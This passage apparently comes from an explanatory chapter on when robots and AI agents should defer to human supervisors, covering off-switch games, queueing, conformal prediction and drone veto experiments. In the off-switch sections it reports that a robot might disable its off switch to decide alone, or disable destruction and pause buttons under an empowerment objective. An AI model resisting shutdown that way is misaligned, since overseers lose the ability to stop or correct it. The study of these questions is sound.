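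Scerri and colleagues derive the rule that an agent should take a decision back once the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's decision over its own. If costs rise steadily and a reply is always equally likely, the agent should leave the decision with the user indefinitely, which is the all-or-nothing result again. For meetings, they assumed that the cost of waiting grows exponentially, and most of the best strategies then ended with Friday deciding.

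Extra time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because a user who is unlikely to reply probably won't use it and one who is about to reply doesn't need it. Scerri and colleagues also prove that no single number of postponements is best for every task.

Their estimates of reply times show why a single time limit failed. On average, users took about five minutes to reply at their workstations, an hour on a handheld computer, and two days when the question was whether to give a talk. A five-minute limit works well if Friday decides about as well as its user, but very badly if the user's decision is ten times as good.

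The new version of Friday planned with a Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing actions when their results are uncertain and affect later choices. It could compare one long postponement with many short ones, and its penalties effectively ruled out a fourth postponement. Users could also set firm limits, such as forbidding Friday to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting.

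Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed, and Friday usually delayed at least half of those without asking. Scerri and colleagues report that it consistently made sensible decisions, though Tambe and Pynadath were among its users and so were judging their own system.

A rescue robot could use the same method at the edge of a rubble field. It could ask whether to cross, tell its teammates it will be late, and set off only if the delay had become worse than the risk. However, the calculation for meetings assumed that a user who replied was always right, and a supervisor looking at a blurred thermal image may be wrong.

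### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a robot has reason to let a human stop it. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It can take an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. It can also switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

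Proposing and waiting is essentially confirmation. The human knows what the action is worth but cannot simply write this down for the robot in advance. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and blocks it if U is negative, so the robot expects to gain at least as much by deferring as by its best choice without asking:

E(max(U, 0)) ≥ max(E(U), 0).

E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. On the left, the human removes the bad cases one by one, while on the right the robot has to accept or refuse all the cases together. If the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, deferring to the human is strictly better.

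For example, suppose an action is worth +40 with probability 0.6 and −60 with probability 0.4. The expected value of acting is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0, the same as switching off. If the robot defers to a rational human, the human blocks the action when it would be worth −60, so the expected value rises to 0.6 × 40 = 24.

Human mistakes reduce the value of deferring. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, deferring is worth 24(1−2q). That is 19.2 if the human is wrong one time in ten, and zero if the human is wrong half the time.

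In the example given by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool. Showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, since the car knows fairly well what it should do and the child doesn't. They accept that a robot should sometimes refuse to defer, and work out when. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

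σ² × (how strongly the human responds to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot).

The human's response is how much more likely the human becomes, on average, to allow the action as its worth rises. An uncertain robot therefore has more reason to ask, especially if the human can tell good actions from bad ones. A robot with a strong opinion has less reason to ask a human who often overrules it.

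The answer also depends on what kind of mistakes people make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that humans err mostly when little is at stake. With a moderate level of error in their formula (β = 20), the human in the example would wrongly block the good action about 12 per cent of the time and wrongly allow the worse one about 5 per cent of the time. Deferring would still be worth 20. A tired supervisor might miss the robot's serious mistakes as often as its trivial ones.

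Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop these assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors. The human can have different error rates for good and bad actions, which is useful for studying automation bias. If a supervisor approves everything, both the good and the bad action always go ahead. Deferring is then worth 0 in the example, the same as if the robot had acted alone, and any time spent waiting is an additional loss.

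Another objection is that an overconfident robot may act when it should defer, and a completely certain one will defer only to a human who never errs. Suppose the robot believes the action is good with probability 0.99, when the true figure is still 0.6, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 39.0 and deferring 37.6, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 0 and deferring is worth 21.6.

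Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that designers should give robots an accurate picture of their own uncertainty. Making a robot artificially unsure would encourage it to ask, but also make it less useful. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

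That advice is hard to follow, because a designer who has overestimated the robot's accuracy will probably misjudge its uncertainty as well. Software agents show a related weakness. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested AI models on 156 scenarios, and every model stopped to ask the user less often when acting than when judging whether an action needed a question. A fixed query mode offers some protection, because an overconfident robot still has to ask if the designer requires confirmation for every victim report.

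A robot could also learn how much to trust its supervisor. In *Learning to Trust* (2025), an agent can ask for a suggestion at a penalty, and it weighs the answer by its estimate of how reliable the adviser is. The situation can change while the agent asks. In one test problem, the agent has to catch a target that keeps moving while the agent stands still to ask.

The original game makes two other simplifying assumptions that matter for real queries. The first is that the robot can learn what the action is worth only from the human's choice. If it had another source of information, it might have reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide by itself. The second is that the human knows exactly what the action is worth, whereas a supervisor often sees only a few pictures. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases where the players see only part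 of the situation.

### When several robots need the same supervisor

A robot that asks a question also takes up supervisor time that other robots may need. If the supervisor is busy, the wait depends on how many queries are already in line, and a robot may do better not to join the line and to cope alone, which queueing theorists call balking.

P. Naor described the basic rule in 1969. A customer who gains R from service and loses C for each unit of time spent waiting should join the line behind n others if R is at least n × C/μ, where 1/μ is the average time to serve one customer. In the illustrative calculation, the supervisor's check was worth 7 and each minute of waiting subtracted 1. If each query takes the supervisor two minutes, a robot should join the line behind three others, for a wait of six minutes, but not behind four.

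Customers in Naor's model lose nothing by leaving the line, but a robot that leaves without help may fail. Raeissi (2018), in *Modeling Supervisory Control in Multi-Robot Applications*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Verona, adapts Naor's rule to robotic boats that collect data on rivers and lakes. A boat asks for help if its battery is low, if it has to cross a dangerous area, or if it is about to go where it may lose its connection. In the simulation, the chance of failing without help is 90, 40 and 20 per cent respectively. Raeissi makes the benefit of getting help proportional to that chance, so a boat with a low battery will accept a line four and a half times as long as a boat that may lose its connection, if both have the same penalty for waiting. The penalty is higher for a boat with many places left to visit.

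This rule considers one decision at a time, but a boat that joins the line also lengthens the wait for boats that ask later, and a boat that balks and fails takes up extra supervisor time. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, Raeissi and Farinelli (2018) therefore had simulated boats learn by trial and error when to join. The reward for joining shrank as the expected wait grew. A boat that balked received a small reward if it managed alone and a penalty if it failed.

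After training, Raeissi and Farinelli ran 30 simulations in which five boats had to visit 30 locations. Boats that could see the length of the line for the operator earned 56 per cent more reward than boats that could not, and waited 40 per cent less on average. They cut the team's idle time by up to 68 per cent compared with a system in which every boat joined the line and the operator answered in order of arrival. They also did better than boats that always joined a line in which the shortest job went first.

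The operator in these simulations was a random number generator, so the results don't show how real people cope with such a line. Requests also came in almost as fast as the operator could handle them (0.25 against 0.27 per unit of time), so there was a lot of waiting time to save. Most importantly, a failure only delayed the boats, which is why Raeissi and Farinelli accept some failures. A rescue robot that balks may leave a trapped person unreported, and saving idle time doesn't make up for that.

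Other systems check whether people are free before a robot sets out. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) describes two simple rules for delivery robots that need staff to load them and receive the goods. Under the first, a robot leaves only if it can meet the deadline and suitable workers are idle at both ends. The stricter rule also requires an empty queue and two idle workers for each job. Both rules are based only on who is free when the robot leaves, although a nurse who is idle then may be busy by the time it arrives.

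A robot may also be able to find the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study software agents that share one person's attention and lack a piece of information. Each agent can search for it, ask the person, or work on parts of the task that do not need it. Similarly, the rescue robot could look at the warm shape from another angle, send a query, or map the rest of the room first.

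Wang and colleagues show that an agent can be better off asking a person sooner when it has other work to do. It can do that work while it waits for an answer, whereas searching first would delay the work. An agent with nothing else to do would waste the time spent waiting, so it may as well search before it asks. In one of their examples, one extra unit of work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50 to 75 per cent.

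They also let agents withdraw a question after finding the answer. This never raises costs, but it can increase the number of questions people answer, because agents lose less by asking early. A supervisor who judges robots only by how rarely they ask will therefore sometimes prefer the worse design.

Choosing which question the person should answer first is harder. In another of their examples, task A is urgent, but its agent will probably find the answer by searching. Task B is less urgent, and its agent probably won't find the answer. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first and let A's agent search, because they will then probably be free for C. Adding C reverses the order of A and B although neither has changed, so no rule that scores each task separately, such as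 sorting queries by urgency, can be best in every case.

Wang and colleagues propose a method that optimises timing by estimating how much the tasks in each pair delay each other when they share the same person. In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07 per cent of the best possible, and 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. They assume that the person's answers and the results of successful searches are always correct, so the method does not account for a rushed supervisor answering badly.

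### Asking a person to confirm a command

A robot can also question a decision the human has already made. Suppose the supervisor orders the rescue robot to discard a sighting. The robot could obey immediately or ask, "Discard this sighting?" This has the form of a confirmation query, but the robot is asking the supervisor to confirm their own decision.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give two reasons for a robot to ask before obeying a command. First, the supervisor may have given the command by mistake. Second, if the action is irreversible, obeying ends the supervisor's chance to reconsider, so a delay keeps the choice open for longer. Their robot tries to keep people able to achieve as many different goals as possible, rather than trying to work out what they want. It eventually obeys, because people who could never get a robot to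 do anything would have less power over what happens.

They analyse a person who wants the robot to do either A or B, and who picks the wrong one with probability ε each time. The robot acts after k matching answers in a row, counting the original command. If any answer differs, they start again. Each step also makes the result slightly less valuable, by a factor γ. The robot should choose the k that maximises

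γᵏ(1−ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1−ε)ᵏ − εᵏ)).

With ε = 10 per cent and γ = 0.99, the best k is 2, so the robot asks once. The formula gives 0.891 for obeying immediately, 0.964 for asking once and 0.958 for asking twice. Leaving the delay aside, one question reduces the chance of carrying out the wrong command from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. A second question would remove most of the remaining errors, but the loss from the extra delay would outweigh that gain.

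Other error rates give different answers with the same γ:

| Chance of a mistake each time | Best number of confirmations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 30% | 2 |
| 50% | 0 |

A person who rarely makes mistakes doesn't need to be asked. If the answers are no more accurate than chance, asking for more of them only adds delay.

The benefit of asking again depends on each mistake being independent of the last. That is plausible for a slip of the finger, but a supervisor who has misread the map will probably give the same wrong answer twice. People who are used to being asked may also click "yes" without reading, and Fong's volunteers quickly tired of repeated questions. The robot could improve its chances of getting a correct answer by showing something new with the question, such as another picture of the warm shape.

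The same objective can also lead the robot to disable its off switch. In most of the cases Heitzig and Potham analyse, the robot would let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently deprive them of its help. It would also disable the pause button if it expected people to press it too often, or if they depended heavily on its help.

A long task also raises the question of how often to ask. If a robot gets each of 30 steps right 97 per cent of the time, it has only about a 40 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake. Asking after every step would catch errors early but take up nearly all the supervisor's time. If the robot asks only at the end, an error in step 3 can ruin the 27 steps after it.

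Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate where to place user checks in tasks done by software agents. They first watched eight people supervise such agents. When something went wrong, the participants typically went through the record from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. The researchers then built a model that spaces the checks to minimize the expected total time, including repairs.

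In a test with 48 people, checks placed this way reduced completion time by 13.54 per cent compared with a single check at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. Participants did not use a version that asked after every step, so the test supports asking more than once but does not show how much worse it would be to ask every time.

All these calculations treat a person's answer as information, so a robot that is accurate enough will eventually calculate that it need not ask. Sometimes, however, the robot also needs permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) handles permission separately. An agent weighs the expected benefit of an answer against the burden of the question, but it also keeps a record of what it may do, which changes only when someone verifiably gives or withdraws consent. A rescue service that requires a person to approve victim reports could build its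 robots the same way. The robot would then have to ask before every report, even if its own calculation favoured acting alone.

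## Answers given without a human: default, random and computed

A robot that asked permission for every decision would exhaust its supervisor, so it has to make many decisions alone. The designer must plan for these in advance and can set a default answer, have the robot choose at random, or write software that computes the answer. That software can also determine when to ask a person.

### Fixed defaults

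A fixed default takes almost no computation, and because the answer never varies, people who work near the robot can learn what it will do.

Many defaults are a version of either "stop and wait" or "carry on". Stopping is popular because a stationary robot usually does less damage than a moving one, and the supervisor can still choose later. But whether stopping is safe depends on where the robot is and what it is doing. A delivery robot can wait on a wide pavement for ten minutes without bothering anyone. A driverless car that stops in the middle of a junction, as some robotaxis have, blocks the crossing traffic and perhaps an ambulance, so it would do better to clear the junction first. A drone that hovers while it waits drains its battery, and a robot arm that cuts power to its motors may drop what it is holding.

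Sometimes neither stopping nor carrying on is a good default. If the rescue robot stops when it loses its radio link, it may never get the link back. If it carries on, it may find a victim and have no way to tell anyone. Driving back to the last place with a signal is probably better than either.

The designer can add exceptions, such as "stop, but leave the junction first". Each exception works only if the robot recognises the situation, and a car that doesn't detect that it is in a junction will stop there anyway. Defaults also make robots fail at the same time. If a whole team is set to stop when the network fails, a dozen robots may do so in the corridor the rescuers need.

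A supervisor influences a default answer before the mission. In Petersen and von Stryk's scheme, for example, one central setting determines whether robots report events that have no policy of their own. The log is easy to read afterwards because it only has to record the situation and the rule. It can show that the robot followed the rule, but a person has to judge whether the rule suited the situation.

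### Random choice

Randomness is useful when nothing distinguishes two robots. Suppose two identical rescue robots arrive on opposite sides of a doorway that is wide enough for only one. They run the same program and have the same sensor readings, so a fixed rule would make them either both go and block each other or both wait.

When two robots at the door each go or wait with probability one half, exactly one goes in two of the four equally likely results. A round therefore succeeds half the time, and the robots need two rounds on average. The chance that they are still stuck after five rounds is 1 in 32. One half is the best probability because, if each robot goes with probability p, a round succeeds with probability 2p(1−p), which is highest at one half. With three robots, each should go with probability one third, and a round succeeds four times in nine.

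The coin tosses have to be independent. Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and two robots with the same software and the same seed would make identical choices forever. If the robots can exchange serial numbers, letting the one with the lower number go first solves the problem immediately without randomness.

Choosing at random also helps against an opponent. A robot goalkeeper that always jumps left will save few shots once the other team notices, but one that jumps left or right at random will pick the correct side half the time, whatever the other team does. Random choices also help a robot learn. A robot that always takes the corridor it currently rates as fastest will never discover that another has become faster, so it may be worth trying a random corridor on, say, every twentieth trip.

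Researchers use random choice as a baseline too. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied simulated robot arms run by AI models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. An arm could hand any decision to an expert, in this test another program. With one of the models, the arm completed 62.8 per cent of its tasks without help. Asking for help at about half of all decision points raised this to 65.5 per cent when the points were chosen at random and 72.0 per cent when they were the points where the arm was most uncertain, so most of the improvement came from asking at the right time. On one of the four groups of tasks, the arm did slightly worse with random help than with none. *VLAConf* (2026) similarly compares asking when confidence is low with asking at random and at a fixed time.

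Random choice is a poor answer when some options do more harm than others. A rescue robot that chose at random, with equal odds, between reporting, discarding and driving closer would discard a third of the real victims it found. If nobody else is reacting to the robot, the expected result of a random choice is the average of the results expected from each option, which is never better than the best of them.

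A random choice is hard to account for afterwards. Saying that the coin came up tails explains why the robot discarded a sighting but does not justify it. A reviewer can also learn almost nothing from a single decision about whether the robot is working properly, because any option on the list is consistent with the rule. The log should at least record the options, their probabilities and the draw. Before the mission, the supervisor can check the list and remove any option they would not accept, because the robot will eventually pick it.

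### Computed answers and conformal prediction

An algorithm usually scores each possible answer by its expected value, as in the earlier comparison of expected losses, and picks the best. Unlike a fixed default, it takes the circumstances into account, but it needs good probability estimates.

Many robots now use language models to turn instructions into plans, but these models often attach high confidence to wrong answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed KnowNo, a method that uses the models' confidence scores without assuming they are accurate. It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns the scores into a set of plausible answers. The set contains the right answer at a rate the user chooses.

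Here is how it could work for the rescue robot, with invented numbers:

1. Collect past cases with known answers, such as 19 warm shapes that people have since identified.
2. For each case, note how much confidence the software gave to the answer that turned out to be right.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, say 10 per cent. With 19 cases, the threshold is then the second-lowest confidence on the list. Suppose it is 0.25.
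4. For a new shape, keep every answer with a confidence of at least 0.25.
5. If one answer remains, act on it. If several remain, ask.

If the software gives "report" 0.85, "drive closer" 0.10 and "discard" 0.05, only "report" remains and the robot sends the report. If the scores are 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08, "report" and "drive closer" remain and the robot asks the human.

The threshold is the second-lowest value because this keeps the chance of dropping the right answer to 2 in 20, provided the new shape comes from the same kind of situation as the old ones. The confidence in its right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and the answer drops out only if that confidence lands in one of the two lowest. In general, with N past cases and an error rate of ε, the threshold is the confidence in place (N+1)ε, rounded down, counting from the lowest. This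 holds even if the confidence scores are inaccurate. If they are poor, the threshold falls, more answers remain and the robot asks more often.

In KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. If a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should end up with two plausible steps and ask which bowl the person means. The system shows the remaining options without pre-selecting one, so this is a supervisor decision with a shortlist. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest confidence in each sequence, so the guarantee covers the whole plan. They used 400 calibration cases, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

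They tested the method on two physical robots. An arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target of 75 per cent correct plans, and a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent. "Simple set" is a cruder method that adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a limit.

| Robot | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | How often it asked |
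|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting arm | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting arm | Simple set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting arm | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen robot | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen robot | Simple set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen robot | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets with fewer questions than the cruder method, but it was still far from autonomous. The sorting arm asked for help at least once in 92 per cent of its trials. Ren and colleagues also tested an older model, GPT-3.5, without the robot. The model strongly favoured the last options on the list, whatever they were. It still reached the target, but needed help in 86 per cent of cases.

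### What the guarantee leaves out

The kitchen robot had a correct plan 87 per cent of the time but finished the task only 76 per cent of the time. The guarantee covers choosing the right step, and assumes that the robot has recognised the objects correctly and can carry out the step.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) takes the robot's physical ability into account. The robot arm generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes that result in words. A second model compares these descriptions with the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If one movement remains after calibration, the arm carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and demonstrate the movement, and later learns from the correction.

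The arm was calibrated on 80 examples and tested on 40, and it met its target of 85 per cent. In ambiguous cases, asking for clarification raised the success rate by a further 15 percentage points. When placing a cup, the arm needed human help for 6 per cent of its steps with the new method, compared with 10 per cent when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16 per cent when the arm asked whenever several versions of its control program disagreed. When inserting a block, the figures were 5, 6 and 26 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because it counts a spoken or typed clarification as a single step of help. The guarantee also depends on the descriptions matching what the movements would do.

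KnowNo also assumes that people answer correctly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that it therefore does nothing to make its questions easy to answer. If the kitchen robot asks for help with 67 per cent of its tasks and people get 5 per cent of those answers wrong, up to about 3 per cent of all tasks fail because of wrong answers, which the guarantee does not cover.

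The guarantee is also an average over all cases, including the ones where the robot asks. Suppose the rescue robot has a 10 per cent error rate and acts alone on half the shapes it finds. If all the errors fall in that half, it is wrong in 20 per cent of the decisions it makes alone. A supervisor would therefore be wrong to read "90 per cent guaranteed" as the reliability of each unsupervised decision.

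The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble those used for calibration. A robot calibrated in office buildings has no guarantee in a burning factory. Changing the robot can also break the guarantee. The robot arms in the study by Liu and colleagues stored the expert's corrections and used them later, which changed their behaviour, so the researchers recalibrated after every update. Their method, which tests thresholds on complete tasks, met its success target in 11 of 12 settings, but the targets were modest. On the longest tasks, a robot using one of the models asked for help at 66 per cent of decision points and still succeeded only 43 per cent of the time, which met the target of 40 per cent.

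A high success target can also make the robot ask many questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduces the number by accounting for calibration while training the language model. The training penalizes the model whenever a wrong action passes the threshold along with the right one. This lowered the rate of questions in simulated planning tasks compared with other training methods, and the team also tried the trained model on a physical robot in unfamiliar settings. The method still needs a new calibration after training to set the threshold.

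### Giving each mistake its own weight

Conformal prediction treats every wrong answer alike. For the rescue robot, discarding a living person would count the same as driving closer to a heating pipe.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, starts from the harm instead. The software estimates how likely it is that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. The operator supplies a table of losses, and the robot takes the action with the lowest expected loss. These are the values Derner uses:

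| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction is 90 per cent likely to be clear and 10 per cent likely to be unsafe. Executing it has an expected loss of 2, asking 1.1 and refusing 3.6, so the robot asks. If the remaining 10 per cent is "infeasible" instead, executing has an expected loss of only 0.3, so the robot goes ahead. Its confidence is the same in both cases, but executing an unsafe instruction is a much worse mistake than trying to execute an infeasible one.

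The operator can change how cautious the robot is by changing the table. With the values above, and "unsafe" as the only alternative, the robot executes an instruction if it is more than 94.7 per cent sure that the instruction is clear. If the operator raises the loss for an unsafe action from 20 to 100, the robot has to be 99 per cent sure. The algorithm breaks ties by a fixed default order of asking, then refusing, then executing.

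In tests on household instructions, the system's average loss was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, one of which was telling the model the losses. The system carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. The tests used only text, with three small language models and no physical robot. In unfamiliar settings, the system's advantage was statistically significant in only about half the comparisons, though it never did significantly worse.

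The probabilities also need to be fine-grained. A simple way to estimate them is to ask the model ten times and count the votes. But if a unanimous vote for "clear" is right only 90 per cent of the time and the threshold is 94.7 per cent, the robot will always ask before acting. When the probabilities came from votes alone, two of the six model set-ups never executed a clear instruction.

### Whether the robot can judge its own uncertainty

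An alternative to calibration is to let the model decide when to ask. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) tested six AI models on simulated robot failures, such as an object slipping out of the gripper. A model could act on its own diagnosis or ask a scripted stand-in for a human, which was right 80 per cent of the time. A correct repair carried a penalty of 1 unit, and a wrong one added 10.

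How often a model should ask depends on the price of a question:

| Price of a question | Ask if the diagnosis is right less often than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 10 | Never ask |

The models asked roughly as often when the price rose fourfold, and their stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. The researchers also moved the option "cannot be determined" from the bottom of the list to the top for six combinations of model and failure type. In three of them, this cut the share of cases in which the models declined to give a diagnosis from between 78 and 100 per cent to between 0 and 6 per cent. The models' apparent caution in those cases was a reaction to the order of the options. Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should depend on measured accuracy and stated costs. *INSIGHT* (2025) instead trains a robot arm to recognise when it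 needs help, using labelled examples of steps and whole attempts that went badly.

Better sensor data sometimes helps a robot more than a person can. In the same simulated failures, a specially trained program found the cause of a slipped grasp at most 55 per cent of the time from camera images, but 99 per cent of the time from force-sensor data. Four of the six AI models also improved when they received the force data as a few lines of text.

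Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, tested this on a physical arm with a wrist camera. The arm could move the camera, ask the user or pick an object. They compared it with a robot that guessed and two that asked questions without moving the camera, in 36 trials across nine tabletop scenes. Asking generally worked if the right object was in view. In the two scenes where it was out of view, the robots with a fixed camera could only offer the wrong objects, so no answer from the user would have helped. The arm that moved its camera found the right one. Each method had only one trial per scene, so the results demonstrate the problem but give little evidence of how often it occurs.

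### Checking computed answers afterwards

A useful log of a computed answer records the sensor data, the options, their scores, the threshold and the software version. A reviewer can then rerun the decision and see whether a different threshold or table of losses would have changed it.

Deciding which decisions to review is harder. A robot that asks when it is unsure already brings its doubtful cases to a person, so the mistakes nobody has seen are the confident ones. The rescue robot's false reports of victims are more likely to be discovered than the victims it wrongly discards. Rescuers who follow up a false report will find a pipe, but nobody goes to the location of a discarded victim, and the log entry looks like that of any other confident decision.

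A supervisor could therefore check a random sample of the discarded sightings. If the robot is wrong in 5 per cent of them, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. In a rescue, someone would have to do this during the mission, while any victims the robot wrongly discarded could still be helped.

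## Simulator experiments comparing confirmation with veto

In a 2002 experiment, people supervising simulated drones did better with confirmation than with veto. Three years later, MIT researchers reported an experiment in which veto scored best. The MIT experiment did not test confirmation, and its drones had only seconds to act, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

### Ruff's drone experiments

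Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper described the 2002 experiment in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Twelve people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones, under manual control, confirmation and veto. The software's suggestions were always correct for one group and correct 95 per cent of the time for the other, and nobody told the participants how reliable it was.

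The researchers measured how efficiently people carried out their missions and how many wrong suggestions they caught. Participants also rated their workload, situation awareness and trust in the software. People performed clearly better with confirmation than with either manual control or veto. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that performance under manual control fell sharply as the number of drones grew.

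The ratings were less clear-cut, because the effect of each mode depended on the number of drones and the reliability of the software. Confirmation produced the highest awareness, but not always the lowest workload. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) add in their review of such studies, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, that trust in less reliable software fell as people took on more drones and was higher when people took an active part in the decisions.

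Ruff and a larger team compared confirmation with veto again in 2004, with two or four drones, and found no significant difference in performance or workload. In a follow-up with four drones, they varied the time limit for objecting. The two modes still performed equally well, but shorter limits increased workload and worsened performance.

When the software announced an action, participants usually carried it out themselves instead of letting the time run out, which was not how the designers intended the veto to be used. This made veto almost the same as confirmation, since the drone acted when a person told it to, and may explain why the modes performed alike.

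Mitchell and colleagues suspect that these people either distrusted the software or weren't evaluating its suggestions properly. They may also have approved early just to end the wait. A log of button presses would look the same in all three cases, but only some of these people would have caught a wrong suggestion.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues count both of Ruff's studies as evidence for confirmation. The 2004 results favour neither mode, so the case for confirmation rests mainly on the earlier experiment, which had 12 participants.

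### The MIT experiment

Mitchell and colleagues had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Ten were students, nine were air force officers or in officer training, and nine had some flying experience.

The drones flew planned routes to 19 targets. At each target, a drone had to arm its weapon and fire within a 30-second window. Meanwhile, new threats and targets appeared, commanders changed their orders and drones broke down. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person completed a calm half-hour session with seven such events and a busy one with 13.

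Each participant used only one of four kinds of support, so there were three people in each group.

| Support | What the software did | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table | The person |
| Timeline | Drew the schedule as a coloured timeline | The person |
| Collaborative | Also predicted when the person would be overloaded and suggested which deadline to postpone | The person |
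| Veto | Drew the timeline and announced each arming and firing up to 30 seconds ahead | The software, unless the person objected |

Participants could score up to 1,000 points for destroying the right targets on time and checking the damage, and they lost points for mistakes. The average score was 734. In the calm session, the groups' scores did not differ significantly. In the busy session, the veto group scored significantly higher than the collaborative group, but not significantly higher than the other two groups.

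The table below shows which groups did best and worst overall. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce differences at least this large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Measure | Best | Worst | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Veto | Collaborative | 0.076 |
| Total time drones spent waiting | Veto | Collaborative | 0.018 |
| Wrong targets destroyed | Timeline, collaborative | Manual, veto | 0.878 |
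| Workload, as rated by participants | Veto, timeline | Manual, collaborative | 0.779 |
| Speed of answering a commander's questions | Timeline | Manual | 0.002 |

Only waiting time and answering speed meet that standard. The pace of the session had a stronger effect than the kind of support and significantly changed all five measures.

Veto reduced waiting partly because the software took over much of the routine work. In the other groups, a person had to give two commands for each target, up to 38 commands in half an hour, each within a few seconds of the right moment. But veto did not clearly free people's attention. The veto group was about as slow as the manual group to answer the commander's questions, perhaps because keeping up with what the software was doing took effort.

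The collaborative group's poor result surprised the researchers. The group's software highlighted the periods in which several drones would need attention at once. Participants had to send a request to postpone a deadline, and it succeeded with probability 1 − e^(−t/450), where t is the number of seconds left. A request made 15 minutes ahead succeeded 86 per cent of the time, but one made a minute ahead succeeded about one time in eight. In the busy session, the collaborative group made an average of 27 requests per person, while the other groups averaged between 5 and 16.

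Mitchell and colleagues think people overestimated their chances of a late approval. But participants could ask again every five seconds, and if each request had an independent chance of approval, someone who kept asking throughout the last minute would succeed about 58 per cent of the time. The bigger problem was that the other three drones got no attention during that minute.

This is weak evidence against suggestions in general, since a different way of handling delays might have avoided the problem. It is not evidence against confirmation, because the software's suggestions concerned the schedule and it could not carry them out even if the person agreed.

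### Eight wrong targets

During the sessions, messages withdrew some targets from the strike order, each with an audible alert. The participant then had to make sure that no drone fired on the withdrawn target. Mitchell and colleagues write in their report's summary that veto led to more strikes on "friendly" targets, but the targets hit were these withdrawn ones.

The 12 participants had about 60 opportunities to make this mistake and made it eight times, seven of them in the busy session. The manual group did worst, although its members fired every shot themselves. The veto group made more of these mistakes than the timeline and collaborative groups, but with so few cases, the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

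In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell see the veto group's mistakes as a sign of automation bias. They conclude that veto may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, even if it improves overall performance, but could suit reconnaissance. This precaution is sensible, but the experiment does not show that veto caused the mistakes. Members of the manual group may have made theirs because they had settled into a fixed routine of scanning the screens, or because the withdrawal came too close to the deadline.

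Members of the veto group correctly cancelled an arming or firing 13 times. They used the veto box for five of these and took the target off the drone's route for the other eight, so counting only clicks on the veto box would have missed most of their objections. Changing the route required more steps, and Mitchell and colleagues take its use as evidence that people understood the situation and were not just clicking on boxes.

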